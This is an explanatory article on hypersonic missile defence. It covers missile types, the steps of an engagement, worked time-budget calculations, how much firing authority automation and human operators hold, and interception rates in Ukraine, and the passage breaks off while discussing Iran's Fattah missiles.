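# Hypersonic missile defence, machine learning and the time left for human decisions

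## What is a hypersonic missile, and how is one intercepted?

Hypersonic missile defence aims to detect, track and destroy missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. Russia, China and the United States have the most advanced hypersonic missile programmes, according to *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Russia has fired missiles of this general kind at Ukraine. Defenders usually detect hypersonic missiles late, which leaves little time for decisions. Armed forces have long automated parts of air defence for that reason, and developers now propose automating more of it with machine learning (software that learns from data or simulated practice instead of following rules written by a programmer).

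### Speed and manoeuvre

Engineers give these speeds as Mach numbers, multiples of the speed of sound. In the thin, cold air where the missiles fly, sound travels at roughly 300 metres per second, so Mach 5, the customary threshold for "hypersonic", is about 1.5 kilometres per second. The threshold is approximate and marks the region where heating and the behaviour of the surrounding air start to dominate a vehicle's design. Tom Karako, director of the Missile Defense Project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in the early 2022 CSIS panel discussion *Complex Air Defense* that "hypersonic" describes an attribute many weapons share, not a single type of weapon.

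Ballistic missiles have reached hypersonic speeds for decades. A rocket carries the warhead upwards and burns out, and the warhead then coasts through space and falls back. At intercontinental range it comes down at around Mach 20. A glide vehicle, the best-known kind of hypersonic weapon, is no faster than that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the difference is that a glider can change course after it leaves its rocket. Karako pointed out that the glider may even arrive later, because a roundabout route can take longer than a simple arc.

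Manoeuvring makes a missile's path harder for the defender to predict. While a ballistic warhead coasts in space, gravity is practically the only force on it, so a computer can work out where it will land almost entirely from one good measurement of its position and velocity. A missile that flies on aerodynamic lift is also subject to a force that can change at any moment. If it turns with a steady sideways acceleration *a*, then after time *t* it will be ½*at*² away from the position forecast without the turn. At an illustrative 2 g, about 20 metres per second squared, the forecast is wrong by 1 kilometre after 10 seconds and by 9 kilometres after 30. An interceptor, the missile that a defender fires at the incoming one, has to pass within metres of its target, or strike it if the interceptor works by hit-to-kill (direct collision, without an explosive warhead).

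The attacker's freedom has limits, though. At Mach 8 the same 2 g turn follows a circle with a radius of nearly 300 kilometres, and turning costs speed through drag and adds heat. Karako treated this as a weakness for defenders to exploit. (Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which both make interceptors, sponsored the study he was presenting, but the physics holds regardless.)

Height matters as much as turning. A missile needs some air for lift, but too much causes drag and heating. Gillian Bussey, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Hypersonics Transition Office, told the same panel that the compromise is usually to fly between 20 and 60 kilometres up. An intercontinental warhead climbs to about 1,000 kilometres or more. In the strict sense, therefore, a hypersonic missile combines speed above Mach 5 with sustained manoeuvre inside the atmosphere.

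### Three kinds of missile

A glide vehicle has no engine. A rocket boosts it to hypersonic speed, often on a flatter path than a ballistic missile's, and releases it to glide and turn in the upper atmosphere. China's DF-17 is a medium-range missile designed to launch a glide vehicle. Russia's Avangard, a glide vehicle launched by an intercontinental missile, carries a nuclear warhead and reportedly reached Mach 20 in tests.

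A hypersonic cruise missile keeps up its speed with a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. The missile carries no oxygen for the scramjet, but it needs a rocket to reach the speed at which the engine works. Russia's Zircon was for years the standard example. *The Zircon*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, described it as scramjet-powered, and the Congressional Research Service still listed it as a cruise missile in August 2025.

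That classification is probably wrong. Debris from Kyiv includes a circular metal part with no central opening for air, which closely resembles the front closure of a solid-fuel rocket motor. In *Not Quite a Diamond*, the defence newsletter luftlage matched the part's flange to a motor design in Russian patents from 2019. It found no air intake in launch footage, in a patent drawing of the missile's nose or in film of the nose under test. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, has since published a component list with two solid-fuel motors and no scramjet, and it classes the Zircon as a ballistic missile (Euromaidan Press, *Russia promised a scramjet superweapon. Ukraine says Zircon runs on solid fuel*, 2026).

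Some doubt remains. HUR serves a country at war with Russia and has good reason to play down a Russian "superweapon", and in February 2024 Kyiv's own forensic institute concluded from the wreckage that the engine was air-breathing. The War Zone's *Russia’s Zircon May Not Be A Hypersonic Cruise Missile After All* does not call the matter proven. But the patents and the missing intake are evidence that does not depend on HUR's word.

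China's CJ-1000 and YJ-19 are now the better candidates for a hypersonic cruise missile in service. Both appeared at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and Defense One (2025) described them as scramjet-powered. The Star's *How China overtook the US in hypersonic arms* (2026) reported a Chinese military magazine's claim that they are operational. The parade and the magazine's claim are weak evidence of how the missiles perform in flight.

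The manoeuvring ballistic missile is the most conventional of the three kinds. It has an ordinary rocket motor, but it flies largely or entirely within the atmosphere and can steer there. Russia's Kinzhal, a version of the ground-launched Iskander carried by a MiG-31 aircraft, is one, and the Zircon most likely is too. Whether either manoeuvres for long enough to meet the strict definition is a matter of degree. luftlage prefers a spectrum of manoeuvrability to a yes-or-no label, and the spectrum fits the defender's problem better. The Congressional Research Service includes the Kinzhal in its survey because the missile poses similar defensive challenges to the other two kinds.

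| Missile | Kind | Speed | Altitude | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-17 (China) | Glide vehicle | Above Mach 5 | Usually 20–60 km for the class | 1,500–2,000 km |
| Avangard (Russia) | Glide vehicle | Mach 20, reported | Usually 20–60 km for the class | Intercontinental |
| CJ-1000 (China) | Hypersonic cruise missile | Above Mach 5 | Usually 20–60 km for the class | Described as long-range |
| Kinzhal (Russia) | Manoeuvring ballistic missile | Mach 10, in Russian media | Largely within the atmosphere | Up to about 1,900 km, in Russian media |
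| Zircon (Russia) | Probably a manoeuvring ballistic missile | Mach 6.8 (HUR); Mach 9 (Russia) | About 30–40 km (HUR) | About 1,000 km, claimed |
| Intercontinental warhead, for comparison | Ballistic | Around Mach 20 | Peaks at about 1,000 km or more | Above 5,500 km |

The reported speeds are especially doubtful. Euromaidan Press gives Mach 6.8 as the highest speed that HUR has recorded for the Zircon. The War Zone, using the same database entry, gives a maximum of Mach 8 to 9 and treats Mach 6.8, labelled "maximum fixed speed", as the cruising speed. "Fixed" is probably a literal translation of a Ukrainian word that means "recorded". Russia's chief of general staff said that in a 2020 test the missile covered 450 kilometres in 4.5 minutes and peaked above Mach 8, which gives an average of 1.7 kilometres per second, or about Mach 5.5. According to several Ukrainian accounts, the Zircon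 slows to around Mach 4.5, below hypersonic speed, before impact.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement begins with detection, usually of heat. Infrared satellites can detect the booster rocket's exhaust, so the launch is hard to hide. After the motor burns out, the target is much fainter. Michael Griffin, a former US under secretary of defence for research and engineering, said hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American geostationary satellites normally track. Ground radar can't pick up the missile right away, because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from it until late in the flight. Sensors raise the alarm automatically, and an operator can at most question it or direct another sensor to the same patch of sky.

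Tracking combines separate measurements into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, velocity and acceleration. The software predicts where the next measurement should fall, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and shifts the estimate by a fraction of the difference. When the object turns, successive measurements differ from the predictions in the same direction, and because the software corrects for only part of each difference, the track always lags a little behind the manoeuvre. No person can do this estimation by hand, although an operator can delete a track that looks false. Sensors also have to hand the target to one another. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) describes an American design in which satellites with a wide field of view cue a more sensitive satellite sensor with a narrower field of view, which could then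 supply data precise enough for an interceptor.

The next step is to identify the object as a missile, an aircraft, a decoy or a fault in the data, and to establish whose it is. Software compares its speed, height and origin with known patterns, and friendly aircraft can answer a coded radio query. Hardly anything except a missile flies at Mach 6 at a height of 30 kilometres, so the doubts about this target are whether the track is real and what the missile is aimed at. The same battery may also be tracking aircraft, and mislabelling a friendly one can kill its crew. An operator who doubts a label can overrule it.

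During assignment, battle management (the software and people that combine tracks and rank threats) decides which battery fires, at which target, and with how many missiles. An operator can change the threat ranking, hold a battery back, or save interceptors for a later wave. Fire control then calculates when and where to launch so that the interceptor and its target reach the same point at the same time. Human approval matters most at launch, because every earlier step can be reversed.

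For most of its flight, the interceptor steers towards a predicted meeting point, using corrections sent from radar on the ground or at sea. Each turn by the target moves that point, and an interceptor without enough speed and agility cannot reach the new one. Karako warned in CSIS's discussion that existing interceptors might not cover all the places a manoeuvring target could reach. On some systems, an operator can still order the interceptor to destroy itself during this phase. In the last seconds, the interceptor's seeker, a small radar or infrared sensor, guides it to the target. Nobody can usefully intervene then, because the course corrections come many times a second, far faster than a person can react.

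The last step is to assess whether the intercept worked. Sensors check whether the missile's track ends, breaks up or continues, and a person or a program orders another shot if one is possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that late detection of a hypersonic missile could leave time for only one attempt. A commander who expects this can fire two interceptors at the start, without waiting for the result of the first, but this empties the launchers sooner.

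### Rules, trained networks and language models

Press accounts use "AI" for at least three kinds of software in this sequence, and readers can infer little about the others from evidence about one.

Much of the automation in air defence consists of hand-written rules. For example, a rule might classify a track as a hostile missile if it is above a certain speed, is descending towards a defended area and gives no friendly reply. Another might then tell the system to recommend or start an engagement. The tracking calculation described above is also hand-written, and none of these programs learn. Engineers can read the rule that produced a given result and test it at its boundaries, but a rule can still be wrong for a case its author did not foresee.

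A small trained network does one narrow job, such as forecasting the next few seconds of a target's track from the last few, or turning seeker measurements into a steering command. Engineers choose its structure, and training sets its numerical weights. Training uses either labelled examples or reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. Such a network can be small enough to run in milliseconds on a computer inside a missile. It can fail when conditions differ from those in its training. For example, if a real target turns in ways the simulated ones never did, the network still produces an output, but that output may be useless. An engineer might spot this kind of flaw in a written rule by reading it, but can't spot it by reading the network's weights.

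General language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text and produce text piece by piece. They are far larger than guidance networks, usually run in data centres, and can take seconds or longer to answer, so they can't be used to steer an interceptor. They could plausibly summarise reports for a headquarters or draft a defence plan before an attack, when a minute's delay does no harm and a person can check the result. Success at either guidance or planning is not evidence of success at the other, so a guidance network that hits simulated targets does not show that a language model can rank threats sensibly.

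### Who authorises the shot

With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it selects a target and fires, and nobody is in a position to stop it. These terms describe human control over firing, and each can apply to any kind of software, from decades-old hand-written rules to the newest trained network.

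The Congressional Research Service cites some analysts who doubt that current American command systems could process data fast enough to stop a hypersonic missile. Others suggest that future systems may need autonomous functions. However, faster processing does not require automatic firing. A system could automate every step up to assigning an interceptor to the missile and still wait for a person to approve the launch.

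If approval does not arrive in time, an in-the-loop system does not launch its interceptors. An on-the-loop system fires unless a supervisor stops it, which the supervisor cannot do if the interval before launch is too short to notice a mistake and react. A commander can also give permission beforehand, by switching on automatic fire for one area and only against tracks above a set speed. The human decision then covers a whole class of targets, and the commander may make it hours before the first of them appears on a screen.

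## How much time does a defender have?

A defender's time budget is the number of seconds between detecting a missile and the last moment when launching an interceptor is still useful. It depends mainly on how far away the missile is when detected, how fast it flies, and how far out the interceptor has to meet it. Basic geometry and a few assumed speeds are enough for a fair estimate.

### A worked example

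Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth curves away beneath them. For a radar at sea level, the line of sight to the most distant object it can detect just grazes the surface at the radar itself. That line, of length *d*, forms a right-angled triangle with the Earth's radius *R* and the line from the Earth's centre to the object, which has length *R* + *h* if the object is at height *h*. Pythagoras then gives:

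*d* = √(2*Rh* + *h*²)

With *R* at 6,371 km, a glide vehicle 40 km up comes into view at about 715 km, and a ballistic warhead 400 km up at about 2,290 km. In practice, the air bends the beam slightly downwards, which adds some range, while hills and the radar's minimum beam angle reduce it. A radar whose beam cannot point lower than 3 degrees above the horizontal first detects the glide vehicle at about 455 km.

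Suppose the glider averages 2.5 km/s, a little over Mach 8, and flies straight towards a site that has both the radar and the interceptors. It covers the 715 km in 286 seconds. The defender wants to intercept it 100 km from the site, a point the glider reaches after 246 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1.5 km/s needs 67 seconds to get there, so it has to launch within 179 seconds of detection. Tracking, identification, assignment and the decision to fire all have to fit into those three minutes.

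In general, if *D* is the detection distance, *x* the distance of the meeting point, *v* the missile's speed and *u* the interceptor's:

time budget = (*D* − *x*)/*v* − *x*/*u*

Intercepting the glider farther away leaves the defender less time, because the glider reaches a more distant point sooner and the interceptor reaches it later. In this example, each extra kilometre removes 1.07 seconds, and at 268 km no time is left. Intercepting the glider only 30 km away would leave 254 seconds, but it would protect a much smaller area and leave no time for a second attempt after a miss.

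The constant speed is a simplification, because drag continuously slows a glider. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, estimated from US test data that an experimental American glider, the HTV-2, generated 2.6 times as much lift as drag. Lift has to support most of the glider's weight, so at that ratio the glider slows by about 3.5 metres per second every second. If it crossed the radar horizon at 2.5 km/s, it would take roughly 310 seconds to reach the meeting point, giving the defender about another minute. The glider would have to cross the horizon at about 2.9 km/s to average 2.5 km/s.

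To leave time for a second shot, the defender has to launch the first much earlier. Suppose the first interceptor misses at 100 km and the defender needs 10 seconds to confirm the miss. The glider is then 75 km away, and a second interceptor launched at that moment meets it about 28 km out, 11 seconds before impact. For the second attempt to take place no closer than 50 km, the first interceptor has to launch within 117 seconds of detection instead of 179. For both attempts to take place at least 100 km out, the first interceptor would have to launch 25 seconds before the radar could detect the glider.

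### The cost of late detection

Satellites could in principle let the same defender track the glider from the moment of launch. The glider takes about 800 seconds to fly 2,000 km and reaches the meeting point after 760. With this track, the interceptor can leave as late as 693 seconds after the glider's launch. The defender has time for two attempts at 100 km or further if the first interceptor has the range and leaves within 489 seconds of the glider's launch.

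The extra 514 seconds come entirely from earlier detection, since the missile's speed and the interceptor's performance are unchanged. A defender relying on the local radar loses nearly three quarters of the available time.

That is the best case, though. A satellite detects a launch by spotting a bright rocket, but building a track precise enough to aim an interceptor takes longer. The real flight lasts somewhat longer than 800 seconds because the rocket starts from rest. The variations below show how much the time budget changes with the assumptions. Each keeps the single shot, the 1.5 km/s interceptor and the meeting point 100 km out.

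| Change to the example | Distance at detection | Time left before launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 715 km | 179 s |
| Glider averages 5 km/s | 715 km | 56 s |
| Glider flies at 20 km | 505 km | 95 s |
| Radar cannot look below 3 degrees | 455 km | 75 s |
| Radar on an aircraft 10 km above the site | 1,070 km | 322 s |
| Track from launch, 1,200 km flight | 1,200 km | 373 s |
| Track from launch, 2,000 km flight | 2,000 km | 693 s |

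The radar aircraft gives the defender well over two more minutes without any new satellites, but it has to be in the air at the right moment.

### Does speed itself shorten the time?

At a fixed detection distance, a faster missile leaves the defender less time. Doubling the glider's speed cuts the budget from 179 seconds to 56. But different kinds of missile come into view at different distances. A subsonic cruise missile flying 50 metres above the sea at 250 metres per second comes over a sea-level radar's horizon at 25 km and arrives about 100 seconds later. That is roughly a third of the warning the radar gets of the glider, even though the cruise missile flies at a tenth of the speed.

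A ballistic missile on the most energy-efficient path over 2,000 km would fly for about 700 seconds and reach a peak height of about 460 km, according to a standard orbital calculation that leaves out the motor burn. It would arrive sooner than the glider, but because it flies much higher, a sufficiently powerful radar at the target could follow it for about the last 600 seconds, compared with 286 seconds for the glider.

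Officials have often described the problem as one of speed. In 2019 the commander of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that a Russian ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that, depending on its design and where it starts from. Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, tested the comparison with a computer model of flight. (Cameron Tracy then worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for arms control, but the equations and the parameters are in the paper for anyone to check.)

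The comparison used the same rocket for a glider based on the HTV-2 and a ballistic warhead of the same mass, 1,000 kg, so that neither had an advantage at launch. The glider left the atmosphere, re-entered, pulled up and began to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, when it was 3,100 km downrange and travelling at 6.1 km/s. The ballistic warhead flew either the usual minimum-energy arc, which climbs above 1,000 km, or a depressed trajectory, on which the rocket turns early towards the horizontal and the warhead takes a lower, shorter route.

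The glider took 25 minutes to travel from western Russia to the eastern United States, slightly less than on the minimum-energy arc and slightly more than on the depressed trajectory. Drag accounts for much of the result, since a vehicle that starts gliding at 6 km/s has lost half its speed after 6,000 km. The comparison may even overstate the glider's speed relative to a ballistic missile. A modern nuclear warhead can weigh 500 kg or less, and the same rocket could deliver one of that weight over 8,500 km in about 21 minutes on a depressed trajectory.

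Tracy and Wright point out that the halved flight time of 15 minutes implies a launch point much closer to the United States. A ballistic missile fired from a submarine in the Pacific would save time for the same reason. The general had mentioned the launch point, but he contrasted two kinds of missile.

Their summary, that hypersonic missiles are slower than ballistic missiles over intercontinental distances, is a little too strong. It holds for ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories. In the model, the glider is modestly faster than an intercontinental missile on its normal arc, and neither result is close to a halving.

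The picture is similar at shorter ranges. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (2023) describes the American missiles as intended to strike targets thousands of kilometres away in roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Ballistic missiles can do the same, as the 700-second example suggests. In *Hypersonic Weapons: Vulnerability to Missile Defenses and Comparison to MaRVs*, Wright and Tracy (2023) compared gliders with manoeuvrable warheads on ballistic missiles, at speeds of Mach 5 to 12 and ranges of up to a few thousand kilometres. They found that the manoeuvrable warheads did better in many scenarios and concluded that the need for short delivery times is no particular reason to choose gliders. They also cite the budget office's finding that the two types would have similar capabilities in a conflict, but that gliders could cost a third more.

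The main published challenge to the 2020 model concerned how brightly the glider glows, not its flight times. In *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, Candler and Leyva (2022) simulated the airflow around the same shape in detail and found that Tracy and Wright had calculated the heating with the glider at the wrong angle to the air. Tracy and Wright used about 5.5 degrees, but the glider needs about 14 degrees to reach the lift they assumed. At the correct angle, the upper surface stays much cooler. For a glider at 6 km/s, Candler and Leyva estimated a brightness of 22 kilowatts per steradian (a measure of power sent in a given direction) in the infrared band relevant to the newer American warning satellites, compared with Tracy and Wright's estimate of 370.

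This matters because the longer time budget depends on satellites. An older American satellite, with an estimated detection threshold of 20 in its own narrower band, would miss Candler and Leyva's glider, which gives off about 3 in that band. The newer satellites, with an estimated threshold of 6, would still detect it. Michael Griffin's remark about how dim hypersonic targets are is compatible with this, because he was comparing gliders with the usual targets, rocket exhausts, which are far brighter than the faintest targets the sensors can detect.

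Tracy and Wright (2023), in a response under the same title, accepted the new aerodynamic data as an improvement but noted that the change hardly affects flight times. The disputed quantity, the ballistic coefficient, relates a vehicle's mass to its drag. A glider with a lower coefficient settles at a higher altitude, where the air is thinner, so it decelerates at almost the same rate. The question of brightness is still open. An earlier simulation of the same shape by Niu and colleagues gave about 100 kilowatts per steradian under conditions where Candler and Leyva's gives about 18, and the difference in altitude does not seem to explain all of the gap.

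So both sides expect the newer satellites to detect a fast intercontinental glider. Detection is less certain for the slower glider in the worked example. Its speed of 2.5 km/s is below the lowest for which Candler and Leyva calculated the brightness, and Tracy and Wright concede that detection could become doubtful closer to Mach 5. The 693-second budget is therefore less certain than the flight times.

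### Waiting to learn the target

A defender can track a missile accurately and still not know its target. Software works out a ballistic missile's landing point minutes ahead, so batteries elsewhere can stand down, but the area a glider could hit shrinks only as it flies.

Tracy and Wright estimated the size of the area at risk after a satellite loses track of a glider. They assumed a sensor with the sensitivity that an American Physical Society study attributed to the newer generation. In their calculation, the glider became too dim to follow at a speed of about 1.6 km/s and an altitude of 26 km. It could still travel 400 km onwards and 200 km to the side, which put an area about the size of Pennsylvania at risk. If the glider is as dim as Candler and Leyva calculate, the satellite loses it earlier, at a higher speed, and the area is larger. Ground radar narrows the area again over the last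 few hundred kilometres.

The batteries that can shoot at this height protect much smaller areas than that. Their commanders have to choose between firing at a missile that may be heading for another city and waiting until its path makes the target clear. In the worked example, the glider covers 100 km every 40 seconds. A commander who waits until it is 300 km away has 13 seconds left to launch an interceptor that can meet it 100 km out.

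Better sensors do not fully remove this uncertainty, since the missile may not yet have made its last turn. Wright and Tracy found that manoeuvring during the glide can considerably reduce a missile's range and speed, and the lower speed gives the defender some time back. An attacker who wants surprise may accept these losses. A defender with interceptors to spare can fire early and accept some waste, but one with few has more reason to wait.

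### The 90-second figure

A much shorter response time entered public debate in March 2026. Emil Michael, the US under secretary of war for research and engineering, used it in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. His example concerned Golden Dome, a programme ordered in January 2025 to build a layered defence of the US homeland against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarised a scenario in which the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

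The 90-second figure does not fit the worked example if it means the time between a radar warning and impact. A glider would need to fly at 7.9 km/s to cover 715 km in 90 seconds. That is about Mach 26, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit and well above the Mach 20 reported for Russia's Avangard. At 2.5 km/s, a glider would leave only 90 seconds if it stayed hidden until it was 225 km away. It would have to fly only about 4 km up to do so, where the air is far too dense for a long hypersonic glide.

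It is quite possible that a defender would have 90 seconds to decide. Any one of three changes to the example would give that result, with everything else unchanged. The glider could average 3.9 km/s, it could fly at an altitude of 19 km, or the radar could be unable to see below an elevation of about 2.5 degrees.

Michael, however, seems to have meant the 90 seconds between launch and the moment the payload leaves its rocket, long before impact. On the podcast that SecurityWeek was reporting on, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), he said "you've got 90 seconds before it separates", then talked about decoys and about hitting the missile from space. An interview in Pirate Wires (2026) also links the 90 seconds to weapons that fire from orbit.

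The figure of 90 seconds would be right under either of two sets of assumptions. OODA Loop's *Is AI Ready for Golden Dome’s Three-Minute War?* puts the time available for an intercept during the rocket's burn at about three minutes. If satellites take 30 seconds to detect the rocket and establish its course, and an orbiting interceptor 300 km away, flying at 5 km/s, takes another 60 to arrive, 90 seconds remain for a decision. But Michael's wording suggests that 90 seconds is the whole interval from launch to separation, as it might be for a smaller rocket with a short burn. Detection and the interceptor's flight would then take up all of that time, so somebody would have to authorise the shot before the launch.

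In both versions, the deadline is short because the defender chooses to intercept while the rocket is still burning, which has little to do with hypersonic flight. Until the payload separates, a glider's launch looks much like a ballistic missile's, and in Tracy and Wright's model both use the same rocket. A space-based defence would get the same 90 seconds against an ordinary intercontinental missile.

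A defender has good reasons to want that early shot. According to Wright and Tracy, two of the main American interceptors, the Ground-Based Interceptor and the ship-launched SM-3, cannot engage anything below about 100 km, and a third, THAAD, cannot work below about 40 km. A glider slower than about Mach 10 flies too low for all three. But the intercontinental glider in the 2020 model flies for about 15 minutes after its glide begins, so a defender with an interceptor for that phase could try again long after the first 90 seconds.

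## How have defences performed in war and in tests?

Ukraine has repeatedly shot down Russian missiles that Moscow calls hypersonic. The well-documented cases involve manoeuvring ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. There is much less evidence on defence against glide vehicles. Iran claims to have fired one in combat, but there is little independent confirmation. In a major American test in 2025, the defending ship only simulated its shot at a manoeuvring hypersonic target.

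### Patriot against the Kinzhal

On 6 May 2023 the commander of Ukraine's air force, Mykola Oleshchuk, announced that a Patriot battery had shot down a Kinzhal near Kyiv on the night of 4 May. Patriot is an American ground-based system whose PAC-3 interceptors are hit-to-kill. AP's *Ukraine downs Russian hypersonic missile with US Patriot* (2023) called it Ukraine's first known interception of a Kinzhal and its first known use of Patriot. The Pentagon's press secretary confirmed the claim on 10 May, according to The Aviationist's *Pentagon Confirms Ukraine Shot Down Russian Kinzhal Missile With U.S. Patriot* (2023). This added a second source, though not a neutral one, since the United States had supplied the system.

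A member of the Patriot crew said in *Чи витримає українська ППО тиск і удари російських ракет та дронів?*, an article by Радіо Свобода (Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service), that the crew learned what they had hit that night only from the analysis afterwards, so they evidently did not need to know that the target was a Kinzhal to shoot it down.

Russia attacked Kyiv again on 16 May with a large salvo. Russian sources said the aim was to knock out a Patriot system, according to Modern War Institute's *Hypersonic Hype*, which argues that the Kinzhal is overhyped. The Kinzhal was developed from the Iskander, which supports that view. *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, a 2025 Missile Matters newsletter article, says that Patriot's interceptors were designed with manoeuvring ballistic missiles in mind, and that the American ATACMS could make similar manoeuvres about 15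 years before the Iskander entered service. Success against a Kinzhal is therefore weak evidence that defences could stop glide vehicles, which can turn for much longer and at greater heights.

### Falling interception rates

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September. According to the newspaper, as relayed in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025), Russia had probably modified the Iskander-M and the Kinzhal, which now followed a normal path at first and then dived steeply or manoeuvred to evade Patriot.

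A longer Bulgarian summary, Banker's *Financial Times* (2025), traces the rates to Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience in London. It also cites a US inspector general's report covering April to June 2025, which found that Ukraine had struggled to use Patriot consistently because of Russian improvements, including missiles that could change course. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June and stopped seven of 13 on 9 July.

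Interception rates were also low before the reported fall, so the higher rate in summer 2025 looks more like the exception. The Wall Street Journal found that Ukraine shot down only about 10% of ballistic missiles in the six months to spring 2024, as Telishevska reported in *WSJ analyzed the change in the intensity of air attacks in Ukraine*. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from late 2025, gives a rate of about 16% for early 2025.

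The figures for the following months come from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that monitors the air war, and from Ukrainian official data reported in Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Air Force Shoots Down Only 15% of Russian Ballistic Missiles* (2026).

| Period | Fired | Intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months to spring 2024 | 114 | Not given | About 10% | WSJ, in Telishevska |
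| Early 2025, up to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |
| November 2025 | 106 | Not given | About 30% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| January 2026 | Not given | Not given | Nearly 40% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) |
| July 2026 | 195 | 29 | 15% | Fakti.bg |

These rates are only roughly comparable because the counts include different types of missile, and they differ even for a single month. For November 2025, Радіо Свобода counted 20 interceptions from 58 launches, or 34%. Its count left out an attack with 32 ballistic missiles, for which the air force had not said which types it shot down. The air force reported shooting down 11 Kinzhals and 15 Iskander-M or North Korean KN-23 missiles that month, according to UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air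 targets* (2025). If the foundation's figure of 106 launches is right, that is only 25%.

The 6% interception rate for September 2025 is also based on very few missiles. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counted 108 launches in October, 240% more than in September, which implies about 32 launches and two interceptions in September.

RUSI reports that Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals between September 2022 and 24 October 2025, and that Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24%. Ukraine stopped none in 273 of the 345 attacks, and all or most of them in only 18. In the summer of 2025, six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions, so a few attacks can change a monthly rate a great deal. A missile's chance of being shot down depends very much on where it is going, so the 24% average does not apply to each missile.

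### Better missiles or fewer interceptors?

An overall interception rate depends on both the share of missiles that a battery shoots at and its chance of hitting each of those. According to Missile Matters, a single PAC-3 MSE interceptor reportedly succeeded 60 to 70% of the time before the reported drop. If the success rate was 65% and Ukraine fired one interceptor at each missile it engaged, an overall rate of 37% means that it engaged 57% of the missiles. A rate of 15% could mean that it engaged only 23%, with interceptors as effective as before, or that it still engaged 57% but hit only about a quarter of those. Ukraine does not publish the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

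Steeper dives are a plausible reason for the lower interception success. A missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres per second takes about 19 seconds to descend the last 20 kilometres of altitude on a path 45 degrees below the horizontal, and about 14 seconds at 75 degrees. The steeper path gives the interceptor about 5 seconds less to correct its course. Missile Matters notes that Russia could steepen the dives through mission planning and onboard software, without new hardware.

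The two analyses disagree, however, about how a steeper path affects turning. RUSI argues that a steeper path lets the missile turn harder, because the available force rises with air density and the square of speed, while Missile Matters expects it to limit sideways manoeuvre. Sharp turns alone should not defeat PAC-3, which has hit test targets that were much faster than an Iskander. RUSI thinks Patriot's older GEM-T interceptor may be more vulnerable. It also suggests that Russia may have improved the six decoys an Iskander can carry, though its only concrete evidence is reports of a software upgrade.

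The chance of stopping a missile also depends on how many interceptors are fired at it. When Patriot first arrived, Ukrainian crews often fired two or three at each missile. They now probably fire one, according to Missile Matters. If each interceptor has a 65% chance of hitting and the chances are independent, at least one of two will hit 88% of the time. The real gain from a second interceptor may be smaller, because a decoy that fools one could well fool the other.

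Some evidence points to new Russian tactics or technology. RUSI looked separately at places where Ukraine was known to have Patriot, such as Kyiv and Odesa, and still found a downward trend. This partly rules out the explanation that Russia was simply attacking undefended places, but the defended ones may have been short of interceptors.

Later events make the shortage look more important. On 29 November 2025, almost two months after the Financial Times report, Ukraine shot down all four Iskander-Ms in an attack on the Kyiv region, according to Радіо Свобода. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung suggests that a delivery of PAC-3s may explain why interception rates recovered in January 2026. A Bloomberg analysis of air force data, published in Hindustan Times as *Ukraine's air shield depletes without US interceptors as Russia escalates attack*, found that higher interception rates broadly coincided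 with announced Patriot deliveries.

The collapse in Ukraine's interception rate in July 2026 fits the same pattern. In the attack of 5 to 6 July, Ukraine stopped none of 23 Iskander-Ms and none of six Zircon and Oniks missiles (the Oniks is an anti-ship cruise missile). Fakti.bg attributes the month's 15% interception rate mainly to exhausted stocks. Russia had also been putting more Iskander-Ms into each attack, which would lower the rate even with steady supplies. On 1 August Ukraine stopped one of 27 ballistic missiles, and in the whole month it intercepted eight Iskander-Ms or KN-23s, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026).

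The new flight paths probably reduced Patriot's success in 2025, but the lack of interceptors, which faster decisions to fire cannot fix, better explains its results in 2026.

### Claims of glide vehicles in combat

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) classes the Oreshnik, another Russian missile that Moscow calls hypersonic, as an intermediate-range ballistic missile, so it is not a glide vehicle either. The foundation records the missile's use against Ukraine in November 2024, January 2026 and May 2026.

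Iran has made the clearest claim to have used a glide vehicle. Press accounts often treat its two types of Fattah missile as one. The original Fattah is a ballistic missile whose warhead can manoeuvre as it re-enters the atmosphere. The Fattah-2, according to Iran, carries a glide vehicle.

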